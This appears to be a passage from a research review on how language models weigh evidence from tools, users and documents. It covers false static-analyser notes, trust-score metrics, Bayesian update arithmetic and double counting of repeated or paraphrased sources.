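Chance would produce almost no overlap among so many weights, so the two behaviours clearly rely on some of the same ones. They don't rely on all the same ones, since the overlap is less than half of that between repeated sycophancy runs. The role of the shared weights is less certain. The factual-recall questions contained neither claims nor answer options, so part of the overlap may come from weights that help the model choose among listed options. Protecting the weights that mattered most on neutral multiple-choice questions reduces this problem but may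 not remove it.

The experiment also doesn't show which layers contain the shared machinery. Counting the selected weights in each layer wouldn't help, because ranking weights within each matrix spreads the selection almost evenly, with about 31 in each of Llama's 32 layers. The experiment therefore provides no support for the lens results that placed the effect of a user's opinion in Llama's upper half. Removing the selected weights from a few layers at a time would be more informative.

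### One tool, two kinds of claim

Models can also treat claims from the same tool very differently. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to judge whether C or C++ functions had a security flaw. The prompts included notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each function came in a flawed and a repaired version. The researchers invented notes that a missing safety check was present for some flawed versions (false assurances) and that a check was missing for some repaired versions (false alarms). They compared both with true notes about the same operations.

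False assurances made the model deepseek-chat miss more flawed functions, lowering the share it caught from 75% to 64%. False alarms made it more accurate on repaired functions, raising the share it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. After a false alarm, the model tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, but it often repeated a false assurance as fact without looking further. It disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

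Liu and Gao then chose their prediction and analysis before running seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Six of the seven models were more susceptible to assurances than to alarms. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called nearly every function vulnerable and hardly responded to either kind of note.

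Most of the gap between false assurances and false alarms seems to come from whether the model checks the claim at all, as with the models that could reject a faulty answer in one conversation but gave it in another. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Difficulty still plays some part, perhaps because showing that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that is there. The model refuted every false claim about a function in 36 of 57 cases with assurances and 48 of 57 with alarms.

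Printing the contradicting line of code next to a false assurance didn't help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Using a separate verification call and showing its refutations to the auditing model worked better. On unseen functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

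### Trust in Turkish verb endings

Turkish speakers can show how firmly they stand behind a report by their choice of past-tense verb ending. The suffix *-DI* usually marks direct knowledge or strong commitment, and *-mIş* marks hearsay or inference. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked people and models to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...". Other sentences named a less reliable source, such as the lady next door.

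When the 75 native speakers used either suffix, they chose *-DI* 68% of the time after reliable sources and 52% after unreliable ones. The ten models were much less consistent. With an open prompt, the share of *-DI* also fell for Gemma-3-27B, from 98.5% to 88.9%, but rose for Orbita, a model adapted to Turkish, from 67.5% to 81.5%.

Orbita's reversal is weak evidence of a consistent policy. The significance test counted three nearly deterministic answers to each sentence as separate observations, and Orbita shifted in the same direction as humans under both of the other prompts. Gemma-3-27B shifted in that direction under all three, though not significantly in the forced-choice version. The choice of suffix also doesn't show whether a model has adopted a claim, since it could use *-mIş* for the neighbour's claim and still act on it.

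Karakaş and Şimşek also compared how the layers of Gemma-3-27B attend to reliable and unreliable sources. The largest differences were at layers 31 to 37 of 62, or 50 to 60% of the way up. That is lower than where Llama and Qwen hand off a reported number, and would fit a model that processes the description of a source before the claim takes effect. But the phrases naming the sources differed in length, which can change the attention they receive, and the researchers didn't intervene on those layers.

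## Why a single trust score does not explain what the model adopts

*Scalar trust* is the idea that a model gives each source a single score, which determines how far it believes anything the source claims. Kawada and Kellis argue that one score is enough only if the model updates by Bayes' rule and the source spreads its errors evenly over all the wrong answers. Scalar trust would be the simplest explanation of why models adopt a tool's number more readily than a user's, and an expert's answer more readily than a stranger's. If it held, a developer could measure the score once for each tool and predict what the model will do with any output.

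### What existing trust scores measure

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, score models by *Trust Elasticity*. A model rates a health claim on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It then reads a counter-claim that names a source and a study, and rates the original claim again. The source's authority, a, runs from 1 for an anonymous Reddit user to 4 for the World Health Organization. The quality of the evidence, e, runs from 1 for a small pilot study to 4 for a randomised trial at several sites. The score is

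TE = points moved towards the counter-claim / (a × e)

A model that moves two points scores 2 if the evidence is the Reddit user's pilot study and 0.125 if it is the WHO's trial. The table gives the average scores for three types of claim.

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Reasonable but too absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.727 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
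| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |

The sources and types of study were the same in every column, yet Llama's score is almost three times as high for absolute claims as for clearly false ones. The ranking also changes, since Grok is the easiest to move on overstated claims and Llama on the other two types. Each type contains only four claims, and some of the differences may come from how persuasive the counter-claims were, since each model wrote its own. Because the formula divides by a and e, the score would also vary sixteenfold for a model that ignored the source and always moved two points.

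*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. It scores each tool call by the model's confidence in its own code, calculated as the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position. A two-token program with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. An added prompt instructs the model to accept the program's result if the score reaches a threshold, and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in eight models.

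The Python interpreter is equally reliable on every call. The score varies because the model may have written the wrong program, so it reflects the quality of the model's program rather than the reliability of the tool. These models also made the opposite mistake from most models in the arithmetic study. In every combination of model and dataset that Xu and colleagues analysed, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct tool result. Developers had trained these models to mix reasoning with code, which may explain the difference.

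A third kind of score applies to the proposed answer. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, asked models to classify network traffic from the reports of four detectors, some of which he had altered to give the same wrong label. The trust score of a label is

distance to the nearest known example of any other type / distance to the nearest known example of this type

so a score above 1 means that the traffic most resembles the proposed type. Choosing the label with the highest score was right in practically every test case. But when three detectors were wrong throughout a block of cases, Qwen2.5-7B still adopted their label 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 25% of the time, although their prompts included trust scores.

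The models often misread the scores. Zhang then stated the result in words, such as "supports DoS" (a type of attack), and required the model to repeat it before giving a verdict. Both adoption rates fell to zero. He wrote the new prompt after seeing the failures, so it may work less well on new kinds of failure, but the models clearly had useful information they hadn't been using.

The detectors also reported their own confidence. Raising one wrong detector's confidence from 0.5 to 0.99 did not make any model adopt that detector's label more often, but it made Qwen2.5-7B decline to answer in 13% of cases, up from 1%. A number attached to a source can therefore affect whether a model answers without affecting which answer it adopts.

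### When one number is enough

Suppose that a source is right with probability r. When it is wrong and the correct answer is t, it reports the wrong value v with probability ν(v | t). For a Bayesian receiver, the push towards v over t is

ln [r / (1 − r)] − ln ν(v | t)

The first term depends only on the source's reliability, but the second depends on which value the source reports. If there are N possible answers and the errors fall evenly on all the wrong ones, then ν is always 1/(N − 1), and the push is the logarithm of the odds multiplier from the last section:

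ln [r / (1 − r)] + ln (N − 1)

The push is the same for every candidate answer, so a single number describes the source. If a calculator is right 95% of the time and there are 900 possible three-digit answers, the push is 2.9 + 6.8 = 9.7 nats.

Even then, the trust score determines only the size of the push, not the final answer. A push of 9.7 nats overturns a deficit of 5 nats but not one of 12, so a Bayesian receiver with constant trust in a calculator will adopt some of its claims and reject others. Differences in adoption rates do not refute scalar trust by themselves. A better test is whether the push changes from one claim to another.

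If a source's errors are uneven, the push from a report depends on which value it reports. In the earlier example, one in ten of the calculator's errors was 137, and a report of 137 gave a push of 5.2 nats. If only one in ten thousand of its errors is 138, a report of 138 gives a push of 12.2 nats, although the calculator's overall reliability is the same.

Language models assign much more probability to some wrong answers than to others. In the nine arithmetic models, the characteristic error has an average log-probability of −0.5 to −2.8 nats before any report, compared with −8.9 to −17.1 for the matched controls. If one copy of a model checks another copy's sums, the errors it reports will cluster on a few values.

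The push also changes if the receiver discounts its earlier preference. Under the update law, the total shift is

a × earlier margin + φ

Suppose a discounting receiver has a = −0.5 and a tilt of 3 nats. If 138 starts 10 nats behind the correct answer, a report of 138 shifts the margin by 8 nats. If 137 starts 2 nats ahead, a report of 137 shifts it by 2 nats. A researcher who measured trust by the size of the shift would conclude that the receiver trusted the same calculator four times as much when it reported 138 as when it reported 137.

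The measured prior weights suggest that real models behave more like this receiver than like a Bayesian one. Even if the low weights came from a Bayesian receiver that expects others to share its mistakes, a single trust score would still not explain what it adopts, because such a receiver doesn't assume that errors are evenly distributed.

### Sources that make the receiver's own mistakes

Two equally accurate sources can mislead the receiver at very different rates, because the receiver adopts some kinds of errors more often than others. Kawada and Kellis multiply a source's error rate by the share of those errors that the receiver adopts to get the rate at which the source's errors become the receiver's answers. The receiver adopts 65 to 99% of its own characteristic errors and 7 to 92% of the matched controls.

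The gap between the two shares is widest in Gemma-4-31B and narrowest in Qwen3-4B, where the kind of error a tool makes hardly matters. The tool's accuracy is therefore least informative for Gemma-4-31B, which is the best at resisting arbitrary errors. A test that replaces a correct output with a random wrong number would make Gemma-4-31B look much safer than it is.

These rates overstate the harm, however, because on most of these problems the model already preferred its characteristic error to the correct answer and might well have given it without the report. In such cases, the bad report fails to correct the model but doesn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers also chose the wrong values themselves, so the rates don't show how often real tools or other models make matching errors.

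Errors can also be correlated because the source and the receiver fail on the same problems, even if their wrong answers differ. For example, a source might be right on 99% of the problems the receiver can solve but on only 60% of those it can't. If the receiver can solve about three quarters of the problems, the source's overall accuracy is about 90%, which is far too high an estimate for the problems where the receiver needs help.

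A source's relationship to the receiving model can affect uptake even when it is only a label in the prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that a model conformed to a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when the prompt gave the other agents no group identity, but only 7.6% of the time when the prompt placed them in a different group. With step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 6.7% and 5.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the same agents can be insiders to one model and outsiders to another, no single trust score for them could hold for every receiver.

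### How reliable a source has to be

Whether a source is worth consulting depends on how well the receiver does without it. Kawada and Kellis use four quantities:

- G is the receiver's accuracy with no candidate in the prompt.
- P⁺ is its accuracy when the source proposes a correct answer.
- P⁻ is its accuracy when the source proposes a wrong answer.
- r is the probability that the source is right.

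With the source, the receiver's accuracy is

r × P⁺ + (1 − r) × P⁻

Consulting helps if this is greater than G. When a correct proposal leads to higher accuracy than a wrong one, as it normally does, solving for r shows that the source must be more reliable than

threshold = (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

They report figures for near misses such as 128 but don't say which model produced them. On problems that the model almost never solved, a near miss raised its accuracy from 0.004 to 0.156, presumably because a number that is off by one shows roughly where the answer lies. On problems that it usually solved, a near miss lowered its accuracy from 0.763 to 0.224. They don't give P⁺ for either set of problems, so the table uses assumed values of 0.90 for the hard problems and 0.95 for the easier ones.

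| | Hard problems | Easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (G) | 0.004 | 0.763 |
| Accuracy after a near miss (P⁻) | 0.156 | 0.224 |
| Accuracy after a correct proposal (P⁺, assumed) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Threshold | −0.20 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy with a source that is right 70% of the time | 0.68 | 0.73 |

A source that is right 70% of the time greatly improves accuracy on the hard problems but lowers it by about three percentage points on the easier ones. Because the threshold is negative, even a source that was always off by one would help on the hard problems.

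The threshold also depends on the kind of error. If the source's errors were more persuasive and lowered P⁻ on the easier problems from 0.224 to 0.05, the threshold would rise from 0.74 to 0.79. The formula assumes the receiver's behaviour doesn't change with the source's true reliability. A model that learned to ignore a poor source would have a higher P⁻ and therefore a lower threshold.

In the arithmetic models, the threshold for near misses generally rises with the model's competence on a problem, the share of its unaided answers that are correct. At a competence of 0.1, the threshold is below zero in eight of the nine models. Near misses start to do harm at a competence of 0.16 in Qwen3-4B, but only at 0.47 in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Because competence varies, the same source can help a model on one problem and harm it on another.

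On the problems they solve most reliably, five models lose accuracy even when the source's proposal is correct. The reliability threshold there exceeds 1, so no source of this kind could meet it. A Bayesian receiver with an accurate view of the source would avoid this loss, since it could always ignore the proposal. In Gemma-4-31B, consulting a source that is right 80% of the time lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points at the competence level where the loss is largest.

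Kawada and Kellis also treat thresholds below zero as departures from rational updating, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a receiver knows that the answer is odd and that the source's errors are always off by one. From a report of 128, it can infer that the answer is 127 or 129, so a wrong report can make a rational receiver more accurate.

A further test used the update law to predict the thresholds from how each model treated other wrong values. The predictions were within about 0.06 of the measured thresholds in six models, but off by 0.20 to 0.30 in the other three. For example, the law predicted that Gemma-4-E4B would adopt 57% of near misses, but the model adopted 32%. Prior support and source cues therefore don't fully explain adoption either.

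### When several messages agree

If trust were a fixed number of nats, two independent sources that propose the same answer should push twice as hard as one. The update law predicts less, because the receiver discounts the first message when the second arrives. Starting from an earlier margin m, the margin after two messages is

(1 + a)² × m + (1 + a) × φ₁ + φ₂

If a discounting receiver has a = −0.5 and no initial preference (m = 0), two tilts of 3 nats bring its total to 0.5 × 3 + 3 = 4.5 nats, compared with 6 for a Bayesian receiver. A third 3-nat message would bring the totals to 5.25 and 9 nats, respectively. The discounting receiver's total never exceeds 6 nats, however many of these messages arrive.

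The law also predicts that later messages count for more. Suppose a tool's message has a tilt of 6 nats and a user's has a tilt of 2 nats. The total is 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5 nats if the tool's message comes first, and 0.5 × 2 + 6 = 7 nats if the user's does.

Kawada and Kellis tested both predictions on 300 arithmetic problems per model. The combined shift from two messages was smaller than the sum of their separate shifts. Depending on the model, the shortfall was 0.39 to 0.71 nats for every nat the first message contributed, while the law predicted 0.47 to 0.91. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first message's shift enters both quantities in the comparison, so any noise in that shift will produce some of the predicted pattern.

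The test of order avoids this problem, and its results are weaker. Later messages counted for more in all nine models, by 0.08 to 0.44 nats for each nat of difference between the two messages' shifts. The predicted range was again 0.47 to 0.91. Llama-3.3-70B came close to its prediction (0.44 against 0.47), but Qwen3-32B showed less than a tenth of the predicted effect.

The law fails more clearly when the same tool message appears several times. Going from one copy to eight changed the total shift by between −3.9 and +6.0 nats, although the first copy had produced a shift of 15 to 43 nats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 15.5 nats after one copy and 14.9 after eight. A rational receiver should ignore copies, since running the same calculation again adds no information. But one message had already made the reported value almost certain, so the models may have had little room to shift further,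 whether or not they recognised the copies.

### Paraphrases and shared sources

Models may be worse at recognising a repeated argument when the wording changes. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web documents each. In one experiment, Naphade gave the model up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

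| Model | Changes its answer, different documents | Changes its answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in all four models, although the smallest gap was only about 13 answers out of 200 questions. This advantage appeared only with several documents. With one or two, different documents were more effective in Llama-3.1-70B. When the prompt already contained a document supporting each side, repetition became less effective, and in Llama the different documents lost less of their effect.

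Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. The quality of the texts could also explain part of the result. Three quarters of the documents in GroupQA offer only weak evidence, and one of the published examples is a bibliographic reference. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so their argument may be clearer than those on most web pages. It would be fairer to have a language model rewrite the different documents too.

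The order effect was the reverse of the one in arithmetic. When one document supported the model's initial answer and another opposed it, models were more likely to keep their answer if the supporting document came first, though the difference was only 3.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the documents were in one list while the arithmetic messages came from a tool and a user. But they suggest that no general rule about early or late evidence covers both settings.

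Asking the model which document mattered most doesn't help much. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on only 26% of questions in identifying the document whose removal would change its probabilities most, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents.

In GroupQA, the correct weight for each extra document is unknown. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) introduces problems in which the correct weight is known exactly. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source varies from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they are copies. The prompt includes all of this information.

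Suppose the probability of a yes answer starts at 50% and one source reports yes three times. The next table shows how many independent reports those three count as, the probability a Bayesian receiver would reach from them, and the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight in Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 87% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
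| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Each report is 65% reliable in every row, but the correct confidence in the conclusion ranges from 65% to 87%. Even an ideal receiver therefore needs to know how the reports depend on one another, and a reliability score for a single report doesn't include that information.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly. Haiku overcounted at every level and treated three copies as nearly three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna gave too much weight to the starting probability. Shao and colleagues let Opus and Sol reason before answering but switched reasoning off for the other two, which may account for much of the difference. The Opus and Sol results show that a model can weigh dependent evidence correctly when the prompt gives the necessary numbers, but search results and messages from other agents rarely include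 them.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and the average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Luna followed it in only 165 cases, yet its answers improved. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The same instruction can therefore improve one model's answers and worsen another's, even when the evidence is identical.

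### What a trust score can still predict

The source still matters. In the arithmetic study's joint statistical model, which also accounts for prior support and competence, the source has one of the largest effects. Attributing a wrong value to a tool instead of a user raises the log-odds of adoption by 1.3 to 7.5 in seven models, and by 10.3 in Llama-3.1-70B and 5.4 in Llama-3.3-70B. In Llama-3.1-70B, the increase equals the effect of about 21 extra nats of prior support, compared with a typical gap of 5.9 nats between the model's characteristic error and a matched control.

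A simple policy based on the source alone can also work fairly well. Kawada and Kellis considered a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise gives near misses. They calculated how much accuracy a receiver would lose by always or never consulting it, compared with an ideal rule that consults it only on problems where it helps. The losses are in percentage points, averaged evenly over competence levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

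| Model | Range of thresholds | Cost of always consulting | Cost of never consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.34 to 1.34 | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.23 to 1.00 | 1.7 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.33 to 0.99 | 2.8 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.33 to 1.33 | 3.1 | 29.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.68 to 1.48 | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.03 to 0.95 | 4.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.09 to 1.08 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
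| Qwen3-14B | −0.52 to 0.68 | 0.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.99 to 0.95 | 1.1 | 35.3 |

Always consulting loses at most 9.5 points, and no more than 5.4 in seven of the nine models. It loses nothing for Qwen3-14B, because that model's threshold never rises above 0.68. This contradicts the paper's statement that every model's threshold reaches 0.95, and means a source-only rule can be optimal when the source is reliable enough.

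The ideal rule would also be hard to use in practice because it requires knowing the model's competence on each problem, which the researchers estimated from 24 unaided answers. A developer who can't generate that many answers for each problem will often do well to consult a fairly reliable source every time.

That advice depends on the mix of problems. The table compares the policies only on problems of medium difficulty, which are rare for Gemma-4-31B. When Kawada and Kellis extended the estimate to the whole problem set, never consulting became the better policy for that model. This estimate is rough because it extends the fitted curves beyond the range used in the table's comparison.
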